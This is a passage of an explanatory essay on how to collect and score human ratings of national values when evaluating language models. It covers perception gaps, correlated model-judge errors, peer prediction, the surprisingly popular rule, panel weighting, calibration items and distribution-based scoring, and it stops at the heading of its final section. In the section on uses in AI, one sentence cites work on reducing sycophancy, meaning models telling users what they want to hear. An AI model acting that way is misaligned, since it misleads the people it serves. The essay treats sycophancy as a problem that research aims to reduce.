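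*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* reports a fairer test, in which 320 people also estimated the average American's rating. Six models still clearly beat the average person. However, averaging estimates improved accuracy greatly for people but only a little for models, because the models' errors were more alike. Combinations of people and models did best.

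Abels and Lenaerts (2025) found something similar in *Wisdom from Diversity*, a study of bias in groups of people and models. Majority voting raised the models' accuracy from .61 to .65 but left their biases largely intact. Adding randomly chosen people to a group of strong models corrected more errors.

A human panel may help less with judging national values. People can see how others react to singing on a bus, and their individual mistakes seem to cancel out. In the climate survey, however, most people guessed too low.

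### When a second opinion helps

In the promotion example, 60 in 100 people would apply, but a panel of raters believes that only 35 would. If a model judge also estimates 35, its agreement with the panel only gives the developer false confidence. If it estimates 60, the developer learns that at least one of the two estimates is wrong and has a reason to look for survey data. Averaging the two estimates would give 47.5, which still wrongly implies that most people would not apply.

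A model judge is most likely to add independent information when its answer draws on surveys that the raters haven't seen, which may be in its training data or which the developer can put in the prompt. Powdthavee and Geiger wanted to test inference, so they had to worry about models remembering a survey, but that memory is useful in a judge. The developer also has to ask the model what share of people hold a view, because a model that perfectly imitated a typical Indian rater would reproduce that rater's error.

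A model judge is likely to repeat the raters' error when it has little information beyond the country's name and the usual descriptions of its people. The judge and the tested model have probably learned from much of the same text, so a stereotyped response could win because both models share the stereotype, even if local raters would have rejected it.

Adding a second model judge doesn't solve this problem. Across the four models that Strimling and colleagues tested, the correlations between errors ranged from .29 to .60, with an average of .49. All four, for instance, rated mumbling at the movies 2 to 3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 9, perhaps because they didn't account for speaking quietly being the considerate way to talk there. By the formula for correlated errors, four judges with that average correlation are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number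 would be equivalent to only about two.

Eriksson and colleagues also found that the models they compared tended to do badly on the same scenarios. Two model judges that agree about what is typical of Japan may therefore be no more reliable than two raters who grew up with the same stereotype.

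## Can better questions get more accurate reports from raters?

Raters know more than they can express by picking the more typical of two responses. They know what they value and how their friends live, and they have at least a rough idea of how many people in their country would agree with each response. A developer who keeps human raters can ask them about any of these, or pay them to try harder.

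### Asking for a number

The smallest change is to ask raters for an estimate instead of a choice: "Out of 100 adults in India, how many would choose this response for themselves?" The answer is still a belief about what other people would choose, but raters can no longer take "typical" to mean what distinguishes India or what Indians admire.

An estimate also keeps information that a forced choice loses. Under the threshold model, a rater who thinks that 51 in 100 people agree with a response casts the same vote as one who thinks that 95 do. In the climate survey, 64% of Indians were willing to pay, and the average guess was 28 points too low. But only 20% of respondents there thought that at least half of Indians were willing. A developer who collected votes and read that 20% as the share of willing people would have been 44 points too low. The errors from guesses and votes are 25 and 38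 points in Brazil, and 25 and 41 points in Japan.

Estimates would thus have cut the error by only 35% to 40%, and the average guesses for India and Brazil would still have been on the wrong side of 50%. Raters' hedging would also make large majorities look smaller.

### Asking for the rater's own view as well

Asking raters for their own view as well takes a few more seconds, and they don't have to guess the answer. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, built a dataset of 6,402 paired answers this way. For each of several everyday dilemmas, 924 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore ranked the values that mattered and wrote a response, once for their cultural community and once for themselves. One Singaporean, considering whether a person should stay out of the spotlight, put modesty and restraint first for the community,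 but personally put rewarding competence and achievement first and left modesty out.

Overall, the two sets of answers were similar but not identical. The same people gave both, so differences in who took part can't explain the gap. Yao and colleagues also had language models simulate members of these communities. In nearly every culture, the simulations were closer to the values people attributed to their community than to people's own values, which is another reason to doubt that a model judge would correct the raters.

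Yao and colleagues told participants to describe their community from what they observe today, not from stereotypes. The instruction may discourage lazy answers, but people who believe a false stereotype don't know it is one. Misperception also doesn't explain the whole gap, because participants had to report what their community recognises *or expects*, which mixes what people value with what they approve of. Participants also worked only on dilemmas where they thought their culture's priorities differed from other cultures', and people may exaggerate more on such topics.

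Asking a representative sample of raters what they themselves value eliminates their shared errors about what other people value, because nobody has to guess. Raters may still hide unpopular views, though, and an unrepresentative panel, such as one made up of young men, will report only what its own group values.

### Asking about friends and relatives

Pollsters have tried a question that falls between the two: what percentage of your friends, relatives and other acquaintances will vote for each candidate? Mirta Galesic, who studies how people judge their social surroundings, says this *social-circle question* predicted results better than people's own voting intentions in eight elections between 2016 and 2024 (Complexity Science Hub, *Why traditional polls were wrong about Trump and may be wrong again*). Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues (2022) extended the method to elections with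 many parties in *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties*.

The size of the gain varies. In the run-off of the 2017 French presidential election, the average error in the two candidates' vote shares fell from 4.2 points to 1.9. In one poll before the 2016 American election it fell from 3.3 to 1.6, but in another only from 2.3 to 2.2. Most of the improvement in the American polls came from better estimates for the minor candidates. The error in the predicted gap between Clinton and Trump rose in both, from 0.9 points to 4.4 in one and from 3.6 to 6.0 in the other. In 2020, the question wrongly pointed to a narrow Trump win in the Electoral College, although its average error across states was lower than the usual question's (Galesic, 2020).

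A choice between two responses resembles the French run-off more than an election with minor candidates, so the method may suit it. It could also help with an unrepresentative panel. Suppose 60% of a country would apply for the promotion, but 80% of the raters would. If everyone is twice as likely to know a given person who shares their view, the raters who would apply report that 75% of their acquaintances would too, and the others report 43%. The panel's average is

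0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 43 ≈ 69%.

Social-circle answers from this panel are 9 points too high, compared with 20 points for own-view answers. The benefit shrinks as people's circles become more uniform. If everyone were five times as likely to know a given like-minded person, the average social-circle answer would be 75%.

Asking raters about their friends does little against pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others think because those others keep their views private. Raters can report only the views their friends share with them. Many people tell their friends how they will vote, but if a man wants paternity leave and never mentions it, his friends' estimates won't reflect that.

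### Paying for accuracy

Some raters may not be trying. A developer can mix in questions with known answers, such as what share of Indians told a national survey that children should be obedient, and pay a bonus for estimates close to the survey result. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies incentives of this kind for the preference data that developers use in training. In one of its models, an annotator either commits to the task or labels at random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) is motivated by a similar concern, that unmonitored annotators will save effort by answering at random.

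Both works are about noise, and removing noise doesn't always help. In the promotion example, where raters believed on average that only 35 in 100 people would apply, the advice to apply won 23% of comparisons. If 30% of the raters had answered at random, it would have won

0.7 × 23 + 0.3 × 50 ≈ 31%.

Paying those raters to be attentive would lower the result from 31% to 23%, further from the 60% who hold the view. Payment improves accuracy when raters would be right if they tried. Bursztyn and colleagues paid Texans for good guesses about gender attitudes, but the Texans still made the same kind of errors as people in the global survey.

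Paying raters might improve their accuracy more if they could look things up. Psychologists usually forbid this because they want to know what people believe, but a developer who wants accurate ratings has no reason to. However, the developer could also consult any survey that a rater could find.

### Showing raters the survey first

Survey figures are more useful to raters when they have to apply them to something the survey didn't cover. A rater who has just read that 64% of Indians would pay to fight climate change should have no trouble saying which view most Indians hold, but that rating only repeats the survey. National surveys rarely ask whether people would compete with three colleagues for a job, but they do ask about ambition and loyalty to one's group, and a local rater may be good at judging how these affect behavior in an office.

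Nobody seems to have measured how much this improves typicality ratings, and the nearest evidence is indirect. The Saudi experiment suggests that people take in such figures. Language models also estimated a group's opinions better when Meister and colleagues gave them the group's real answers to similar questions.

Raters might also apply a correction too widely. People can misjudge their compatriots badly on one topic and only slightly on another, as Indonesians did.

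### Why paying raters to agree would backfire

Economists often pay people for judgments that can't be checked against a factual answer. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber had 199 participants read about a person dividing $10 with a stranger and rate how socially appropriate each division was on a four-point scale. They picked one division at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating matched the most common one in the session. This is a *coordination game*, because each player's best answer depends on what the others answer.

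The method picks up fine distinctions. When one person started with all $10, participants most often rated giving away $2 "somewhat inappropriate". When both people started with $5, participants most often rated taking $3 from the other person "very inappropriate", even though the final split was the same $8–$2. The ratings also predicted how other people behaved when they divided real money.

Krupka and Weber define a social norm as a collective perception of what is appropriate, and they designed their game to measure that perception by paying participants to report it instead of their own preferences. The game is therefore a good tool for a developer who wants a model to warn a newcomer about what colleagues will frown on.

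Paying raters a bonus for matching other raters is a bad way to find out what most people value. A rater might have seen the survey in the promotion example and know that 60 in 100 people would apply, but also know that most other raters believe the opposite. This rater earns the bonus only by answering "hold back." The 23% of raters who would otherwise have chosen "apply" have a reason to switch once they suspect that they are in the minority, and if they all did, the ratings would no longer include the correct answer.

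Raters with no idea what their compatriots value would also converge on the stereotype. Players in such games look for an answer that their common culture makes prominent, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. When the question is about a nation, few answers are more prominent than its stereotype. Payment would make the raters agree more, whether the stereotype was true or false.

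### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, published a scoring rule called the *Bayesian truth serum*. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. It works in four steps.

1. Each respondent gives an own-view answer and predicts what share of the respondents will give each answer.
2. The researcher calculates the actual share of each answer and the average predicted share.
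3. Everyone who gave an answer receives its *information score*, ln(actual share / predicted share).
4. Each respondent also receives a *prediction score*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

We can apply this to the worldwide climate figures, where 69% were willing to pay and people guessed 43%.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
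| Willing to pay | 69% | 43% | ln(0.69/0.43) ≈ 0.47 |
| Not willing | 31% | 57% | ln(0.31/0.57) ≈ −0.61 |

These scores are approximate, because the rule uses the geometric mean of the predictions and the climate survey reports the ordinary average. The prediction score adds up, over all answers,

actual share × ln(respondent's predicted share / actual share).

Someone who predicted 43% gets 0.69 × ln(0.43/0.69) + 0.31 × ln(0.57/0.31), or about −0.14. If both scores count equally and everyone made that prediction, willing respondents get a total of 0.34 and unwilling ones get −0.75. These totals sum to zero when weighted by each group's share of the population.

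The rule encourages honesty because people treat their own view as evidence about others. In the climate survey, willing people guessed that a larger share of others were willing than unwilling people did. A willing person therefore expects the average prediction, which includes the unwilling people's low guesses, to be lower than the true share, so they expect "willing" to score well. An unwilling person expects the same of "not willing". Both expect to earn most by telling the truth.

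This argument holds only if many respondents answer honestly and start from the same background beliefs. It fails for anyone who has read about the climate survey, because they know that people underestimate others' willingness to pay. They would therefore gain by claiming to be willing, whether or not they are.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, tested this scoring rule in surveys where they knew how honest answers should be distributed, and found that it made answers more honest. For value ratings, the rule could help when people are asked about their own views and are tempted to make themselves look good. It does much less to correct mistaken beliefs about the country, because the prediction score rewards accurate guesses and people who misjudge their compatriots already think their guesses are accurate.

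### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec later used the same comparison to find correct answers. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they thought others would answer. Most said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be outvoted. As a result, "no" got a larger share of the vote than people had predicted on average. The researchers' method chooses this *surprisingly popular* answer over the majority's.

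Their justification starts with two possible worlds. Everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes in the world where Philadelphia is the capital, and 60% in the world where it isn't. Nobody is certain which world is real, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, below the predictions, which suggests that Philadelphia isn't the capital. The proof assumes that respondents know how the vote would split in each world and differ only in their private evidence.

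Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for trivia questions, which Prelec and colleagues gave to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. These workers mostly predicted a vote close to 50/50, so their predictions gave the rule little information. The rule may therefore help less with typicality ratings, which also tend to come from online workers.

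Another test of the surprisingly popular rule is closer to the problem of shared error. Art professionals judged whether paintings were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 painting, the average professional had a 30% chance of answering correctly, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Every professional had sensibly assumed that expensive paintings are rare, and majority voting counted that same assumption once per person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected the bias by accepting "expensive" when only about a quarter of the professionals voted for it.

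*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) presents the largest public dataset of this kind, with 12,384 answers from 1,152 people who ranked countries by population, films by earnings or paintings by price. In most cases, they also predicted how others would rank the same items. The researchers measured accuracy with a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For people who ranked four items and predicted a full ranking, using the predictions raised the correlation with the true order from .13 to .54 under one voting rule and from .40 to .62 under another.

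### Does the rule work for values?

All of these questions have factual answers that some respondents know. "Would you pay 1% of your income to fight climate change?" has no correct answer, only a distribution of answers. Worldwide, 69% of respondents said they were willing, while the average prediction was 43%, so "willing" is both the surprisingly popular answer and the majority view. But the own-view answers already show what the majority thinks, and the predictions alone would have wrongly suggested that most people are unwilling.

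The rule can even turn a correct result into a wrong one. In Egypt, 30.5% were willing and the average guess was 27.4%, so "willing" is surprisingly popular there too, although most Egyptians were unwilling. The same would happen in all 11 countries where fewer than half were willing, because the average guess was too low in each. For an own-view question, the surprisingly popular answer shows the direction of the perception gap, not which view is more common.

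The problem is worse when the panel is unrepresentative. Suppose only 40% of a panel is willing to pay in a country where 69% are, and the panel predicts 43%. The information scores are ln(0.40/0.43) ≈ −0.07 for "willing" and ln(0.60/0.57) ≈ 0.05 for "not willing". The rule now favours "not willing", the minority view in the country, because it uses no information about people outside the panel.

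A typicality question does have a correct answer, so the rule might do better there. In India, 20% of respondents correctly thought that at least half of their compatriots were willing to pay. Their answer would be surprisingly popular if raters predicted that fewer than 20% would give it. Whether they would depends on what they know about each other's mistakes. Suppose raters put the chance that most Indians are willing at 20% on average, and think that 70% of raters would say so if it were true and 10% if it were false. They would then predict

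0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 10 = 22%,

and the rule would choose the wrong answer. If they realised that only 20% would say so even if it were true, they would predict 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12%, and the rule would choose the right one.

So the rule can overturn a false stereotype only if raters know that others believe it. People who know that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital also know that many others will say Philadelphia. The optimistic Indians may not know what other Indians believe, since some of them probably just assume that others are as willing as they are.

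### Uses in AI so far

AI researchers have started using these ideas, though apparently not yet for judging national values. Hosseini and colleagues propose using their dataset to train reward models. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) turns Prelec's score into a training reward that discourages a model from telling users what they want to hear. The method scores responses in groups of 64.

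Others use *peer prediction*, a family of methods that score people by how their answers relate to their peers' answers when nobody can check the truth. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) name aligning AI systems with human preferences as one application. They looked for a scoring rule under which honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score, whatever their attitude to risk, and found that no existing rule naturally achieves this without strong assumptions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models. It calls the assumption of shared background beliefs unrealistic and proves that a large and diverse pool can replace that assumption.

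These guarantees concern honesty. A large pool of honest raters, or of honest models, can still share a false belief about India.

### Which change to make first

The table lists the options from cheapest to most expensive, assuming the developer already has a panel. The order is a rough judgment, since bonuses can be small and a relevant survey may be hard to find.

| Way of asking | Extra cost | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
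|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage estimate | Almost none | Different readings of "typical", and the distortion from a forced choice | Shared error and hedging |
| Own-view question as well | One question | Shared error | Unrepresentative panel, hidden views |
| Social-circle question | One question | Part of the panel's bias | Like-minded friends, views that friends hide |
| Survey figures first | Finding a relevant survey | Shared error on topics the survey covers | Shared error on other topics |
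| Truth serum or surprisingly popular rule | Two questions and a scoring system | Dishonest answers, some majority mistakes about facts | Unrepresentative panel, mistakes that raters don't expect of each other |
| Payment for accuracy | Bonuses and known survey results | Carelessness | Sincere shared error |
| Coordination game | Bonuses | Uncertainty about the perceived norm | Shared error, which it can increase |

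If the methods are ranked by the error they address, own-view questions come first because they address shared error, the only problem that a larger panel can't fix. Survey figures come second because they address the same error, but only where someone has already done a survey. Percentage estimates come third and social-circle questions fourth, followed by the two scoring rules and payment for accuracy. The coordination game comes last unless the developer wants to know the perceived norm.

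Agarwal and colleagues reported only their raters' judgments of typicality. The easiest way to improve their next panel would be to ask raters for a number out of 100 and report the raters' own views beside it.

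## How should raters be sampled and models scored?

Agarwal and colleagues asked raters what their country values mainly because *PLURAL* had only 31 to 40 raters for each comparison in a country. Asking this way makes a small panel's average more stable, but whether the average is also more accurate depends on how wrong raters are about other people.

### How small is too small?

Suppose a researcher draws 35 people at random from a population in which 69% are willing to pay to fight climate change, the worldwide figure in the climate survey. The share of willing people in the sample varies by chance, with a standard error of

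√(0.69 × 0.31 / 35) ≈ 0.078,

or about 8 points. The researcher could instead ask the 35 people how many others are willing. If individual guesses have a standard deviation of 20 points, their average has a standard error of only 3.4 points. But the guesses centre on 43%, which is 26 points too low, so their typical total error is √(26² + 3.4²), or about 26 points. The 35 people's answers about themselves are more than three times as accurate.

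The contrast is even greater if the researcher only wants to know which view the majority holds. In about 99% of panels of 35 raters, a majority would say they are willing to pay. If the raters instead voted on which view is typical, and 36% of people thought it was willingness to pay, as in the earlier example, only about 4% of panels would get the right answer.

Real panels aren't random samples, and this biases own-view answers more than guesses about others. For the average guess to be more accurate, the panel's share of willing people would need a large error of about 25 points, at 44% instead of 69%. A panel drawn entirely from a group that makes up 40% of the population would be that far off only if the group differed from everyone else by about 42 points.

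The break-even point shifts if people base their guesses partly on themselves. In the climate survey, willing people guessed about 20 points higher than unwilling ones. A panel with too few willing people would therefore also guess lower, so its bias would have to reach about 31 points before guesses did better. With too many willing people, about 21 points would be enough.

The verdict reverses where people know their compatriots well. In Egypt, 30.5% were willing and the average guess was 27.4%. With 35 randomly chosen Egyptians, own-view answers would typically be off by 8 points and the average guess by less than 5. We can calculate how many people a random sample needs before own-view answers become more accurate, where p is the actual share in percent and s is the standard deviation of the guesses:

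n = (p × (100 − p) − s²) / gap².

For Egypt, this gives about 180 people. The table keeps the actual share at 69% and changes only the perception gap.

| Perception gap (points) | Random sample needed for own-view answers to do better |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 190 |
| 5 | About 70 |
| 10 | About 17 |
| 26 | 3 |

A small panel is thus a good reason to ask about the country only if the perception gap is small too.

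The best case for asking people about others comes from elections. In *Forecasting Elections*, Rothschild and Wolfers (2016) compared asking people how they intend to vote, the usual polling question, with asking who they think will win. In 345 state races, intentions predicted the winner 69% of the time and expectations 81%, according to the American radio station KUNC. Rothschild and Wolfers explain that people answered as if each had polled twenty friends. Asking 35 people who will win would then give at most as much information as asking 700 how they intend to vote.

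But voters can check their beliefs against published polls and, every few years, against an election result. Nobody announces how many Indians would put their team before a promotion, so a false belief about that can last much longer.

### Quotas and weights

A researcher who can't draw a random sample can set *quotas*, which fix in advance how many people to recruit from each group, such as women over 60. After recruitment, *post-stratification* can correct any remaining imbalance by weighting each group according to its share in the census:

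weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the panel.

Suppose half the adults in a country are under 40, but a panel of 50 has 40 people under 40 and only 10 older ones. The panelists say whether they would apply for the promotion.

| Age | Share of adults | Raters | Would apply | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 40 | 32 (80%) | 0.625 |
| 40 and over | 50% | 10 | 4 (40%) | 2.5 |

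Without weights, 36 of 50 would apply, or 72%. With weights, the estimate is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise because ten people now determine half of it. The standard error is 8.4 points, about the same as for a random sample of 34 people.

Weighting can't correct for a group that has no raters in the sample. *PLURAL*'s panels in India and Brazil had nobody aged 60 or over. A researcher could merge that age group with people in their fifties and weight the two together, but the Indian panel had only two people in their fifties.

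Weighting also assumes that the older people on the panel resemble older people elsewhere, but those who take surveys online may think more like the young. If six of the ten older people on the panel would apply, compared with only 40% of all older people, the raw figure would be 76%. The weighted estimate would be 70%, still 10 points above the true 60%.

Evidence from the United States suggests that opt-in samples, whose members volunteer instead of being drawn at random, are seriously biased. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) compared such samples with 24 benchmarks. The average bias was 8.4 percentage points before weighting, and no weighting method brought it below 6. The choice of weighting variables mattered more than the statistical method. Adding political variables to basic ones such as age, education and race removed a further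 1.4 points. *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* compared 50 measures with benchmarks and found that opt-in panels were the least accurate kind of sample, with or without demographic weights.

*Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) warns that people in opt-in surveys give many wrong answers about themselves, a source of bias separate from who takes part. Pew Research Center explains that the usual margin of error formula relies on random sampling, so it doesn't carry over to opt-in panels, and researchers have to make modelling assumptions instead.

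Even with 8.4 points of bias, the own-view answers of 35 people would typically be off by about 11 or 12 points in the climate example, less than half the 25-point error of the average guess. An Indian panel could be much more biased than an American one, because it leaves out everyone without internet access. The bias is therefore worth measuring, which can be done by comparing own-view answers with a national survey whenever one has asked the same question.

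Large quota samples are feasible in some countries. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports a comparison of 28 models by 23,404 people recruited through Prolific, with quotas for 22 groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and politics. All the participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't find enough people on Prolific in Malaysia or Zimbabwe to run a human evaluation there, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

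Where recruitment is difficult, covering a country's main groups matters more than matching the census exactly. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 150 people in each of four Asian societies, after checking that they had long experience of the culture. They then looked for variation across each society's main divisions, such as region in China and ethnicity in Singapore. On a standard values questionnaire, demographic groups within a society differed almost as much as the societies did (0.306 compared with 0.354), so a panel drawn from a single group, such as young men, could misrepresent its country almost as badly as a panel from a neighbouring country.

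### Saying who the raters were

Readers can judge a panel of raters only if they know who was on it. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for datasets in which people rate whether text or images are harmful. Of 1,062 candidate records, only eight reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. None of the eight balanced its raters by cultural background and demographics together, and in one, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values.

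In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped predict their ratings even after the researchers accounted for demographics. The effect was modest, explaining on average about 5% of the differences between raters.

Saakyan and colleagues also divided countries into four broad groups by their values and looked for items that only one group would consider unsafe. For example, all five raters from one group found an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church offensive, but none of the eight from another group did. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were of this kind. But an item counted if the split was more likely than not, and sometimes a group had only three raters. With a stricter threshold of 70%, the share fell to about 3%. The 10% is a share of all items, not just the unsafe ones, so it isn't a false negative rate in the usual sense.

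Saakyan and colleagues recommend recording the country where a rater was born or has lived longest, because current residence may reflect a recent move. For a typicality question, recording region and education would also be useful, since both affect which compatriots a rater knows.

### Questions with known answers

A researcher can check a panel by adding *calibration items*, questions that a national survey has already asked a representative sample. Raters answer each question for themselves and then estimate how many of 100 adults in their country would give the same answer. The panel is unrepresentative if the raters' own answers differ from the survey results, and the raters misjudge their country if their estimates do.

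Each country needs its own items, on which the actual majority view differs from the perceived one. Most Indians support women's freedom to work, and most probably know it, so this item can't separate raters who know the actual distribution from those who follow the perceived norm. Willingness to pay for climate action can, because 64% of Indians are willing but most of them think that only a minority is. The same item would be useless in Japan, where most people correctly believe that only a minority is willing.

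Some of these items should be ones where people overestimate how common a view is. Canadians, for example, believe most women in their country want priority in hiring for leadership jobs, but most don't. Without such items, raters who gave low estimates for everything would seem to have a specific false belief about each topic.

Calibration items can also improve the weights. The World Values Survey asks whether work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. If 80% of a panel agrees but only 60% of the country does, a researcher can give less weight to the panelists who agree, much as Pew Research Center did with political variables. This only works with a fairly large panel, because a small one will have too few people in some combinations of age, education and opinion.

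A researcher could correct the raters' other estimates by subtracting their average error on the calibration items. To test whether this helps, the researcher can leave out one calibration item at a time and correct the estimate for it with the average error on the rest. The table shows this test for Indonesia, using the three errors from the surveys of climate opinion and gender norms.

| Item | Error (points) | Correction from the other two | Error after correction |
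|---|---|---|---|
| Women's freedom to work | −7 | +22 | +15 |
| Humans cause climate change | −7.5 | +21.75 | about +14 |
| Willing to pay for climate action | −36.5 | +7.25 | about −29 |

The correction makes two of the three estimates about twice as wrong, so nobody should apply it to a fourth topic. If the errors were instead −12, −10, −14 and −8 on four questions about family life, the same procedure would reduce the typical error from 11 points to 3. It would then be reasonable to correct another question about family life, as long as the same people answered it in the same format.

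For the test, raters must give percentage estimates rather than votes. If the correction fails, a researcher can still report the raw estimates with the errors on the calibration items, so readers can see how far off the estimates might be.

### From survey answers to advice

If surveys are good enough to check raters, we might skip the raters and compare a model's advice directly with survey answers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) posed ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, to three models on behalf of users in ten countries. Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The paper then subtracted each country's World Values Survey benchmark from the scores.

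On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmarks. Japan was the only exception, with advice 0.43 points more collectivist than its benchmarks. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan. This would be direct evidence of stereotyped advice if the benchmarks measured what the audit says they do. The table compares the audit's labels with the World Values Survey questionnaire.

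| Item | Label in the audit | What the survey asks | Dilemmas affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | 3 |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | 2 |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women | 2 |
| Q75 | Gender | Confidence in universities | 1 |
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in the respondent's life | 2 (label correct) |

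The benchmarks for eight of the ten dilemmas seem to come from unrelated survey questions. The scores suggest that the item numbers aren't just misprinted. On "authority", China gets the lowest possible score and Mexico the highest, which is easier to explain if the question was about trust in the government. Jeripity Venkata had another model match the dilemmas to the survey items independently, and the matches were largely the same. But that model chose from the same five items, so this doesn't show that the labels were right.

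In four of the ten dilemmas, Japan's benchmark is 5.00, the top of the scale, so the models' advice could only match Japan or seem more collectivist. The benchmarks also can't be ordinary averages, because a score of 5.00 on religion would mean that every Japanese respondent called religion "not at all important". Jeripity Venkata probably rescaled the national averages so that the most extreme countries scored 1 and 5. If so, subtracting these benchmarks from the advice scores mixes two different scales.

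Even with correct labels, survey answers would not be enough to tell how someone would resolve a dilemma. One of the religion dilemmas is about seeing a therapist against the family's wishes, and someone who doesn't care about religion may still worry about the family's reputation. Some survey questions are closer to the dilemmas, such as whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. That question is relevant to the dilemma of an eldest child with a job offer abroad, but a person who believes in the duty might still take the job and pay for a carer.

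Yao and colleagues tested how well people's general values predict their specific decisions. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire about their values and later ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete dilemmas. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model translated people's own words into the questionnaire's ten values, which may have added errors. But people's priorities also changed with the topic. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction in dilemmas about law and social justice, but gave self-direction much more weight than conformity in dilemmas about personal life choices.

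This also affects *PLURAL*, whose training data came from a language model's guesses about what survey respondents would want in everyday situations. The most reliable way to learn whether Indians agree with a piece of advice is to show it to them and ask whether they agree.

People choosing between responses may judge something other than the values expressed in them. Yao and colleagues studied conversations from an earlier dataset, in which users chose between responses on controversial or value-laden topics and explained why. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the response's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A question about a rater's own view should therefore ask what the rater would do, or would advise a friend to do, and the descriptions of both options should be equally short and well written.

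### Scoring a spread of answers

A survey gives the share of people who hold each view, so a fair comparison needs the share of a model's responses that support each view. Agarwal and colleagues generated one response to each prompt, using a setting that always picks the most probable next word. This finds a model's usual answer but doesn't show how often the model would answer differently.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) drew 500 answers to each survey question from each model. For questions whose options had no natural order, it measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the survey. For questions with ordered options, it used the *Wasserstein distance*, which also takes into account how far each answer would have to move along the scale.

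We can calculate this distance by hand for the promotion example, which has four possible answers. The running total in each row is the share of answers up to and including that row.

| Answer | Survey | Running total | Model | Running total | Difference between totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly apply | 20% | 20 | 0% | 0 | 20 |
| Probably apply | 40% | 60 | 60% | 60 | 0 |
| Probably hold back | 30% | 90 | 40% | 100 | 10 |
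| Certainly hold back | 10% | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0 |

The differences add up to 30. The scale has three steps from end to end, so the distance is 30/3 = 10 points, or 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that always answered "probably apply" would have a distance of 23 points. A vote on which model's response people prefer would favour this second model, because it always gives the majority's answer.

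Scoring a model on few responses makes it look worse than it is. Suppose a model supports applying 60% of the time, the same rate as the population. With 10 responses, it would appear about 12 percentage points off on average, with 100 about 4, and with 500 less than 2.

### Right answers in the wrong combinations

A model can match the survey on every question and still be wrong about which views people hold together. Suppose half of a country wants to apply for a promotion, half thinks adult children should live near their parents, and nobody holds both views. A model that answered each question independently at random, with even odds, would match both shares, but about a quarter of its simulated people would hold both views.

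Williams and colleagues used 193 questions from the World Values Survey to compare two ways of making a small model answer like ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives. In one, they told the model which group to imitate. In the other, OpinionGPT, they used versions of the model trained on what members of each group had written on Reddit. OpinionGPT came closer to the survey on individual questions. The researchers then checked whether simulated groups that scored high on one question also scored high on the questions that went with it in the survey. The correlation between the real and simulated patterns was only 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for the instructed model, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the real survey.

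Both results come from one small model, and the patterns describe averages for ten overlapping groups, not individuals. The results matter most to a developer who wants to simulate a population. If a model's answers about work and family don't fit together, the developer can't claim that it reflects how people in the country think. The results matter less to someone asking for advice about a promotion, who needs only one good answer.

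### Small changes in format

Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models opinion questions, sometimes reversing the order of the options or asking for an answer's label instead of its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in people's answers.

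Leaving out a neutral option had an even clearer effect. GPT-4o seemed to value people from some countries above others when it had to choose whose lives mattered more, but it chose "no preference" every time that option was available. *PLURAL*'s scenarios also require a choice between two options, so a model that sees merit in both could appear to take a side.

All five models are now old, and newer ones may be more stable. But the average difference between *PLURAL*'s tuned models was only about 1.5% of the scale's width, so even minor instability would matter. Before attributing such a difference to culture, a researcher should check that it remains when the wording changes.

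### A complete protocol

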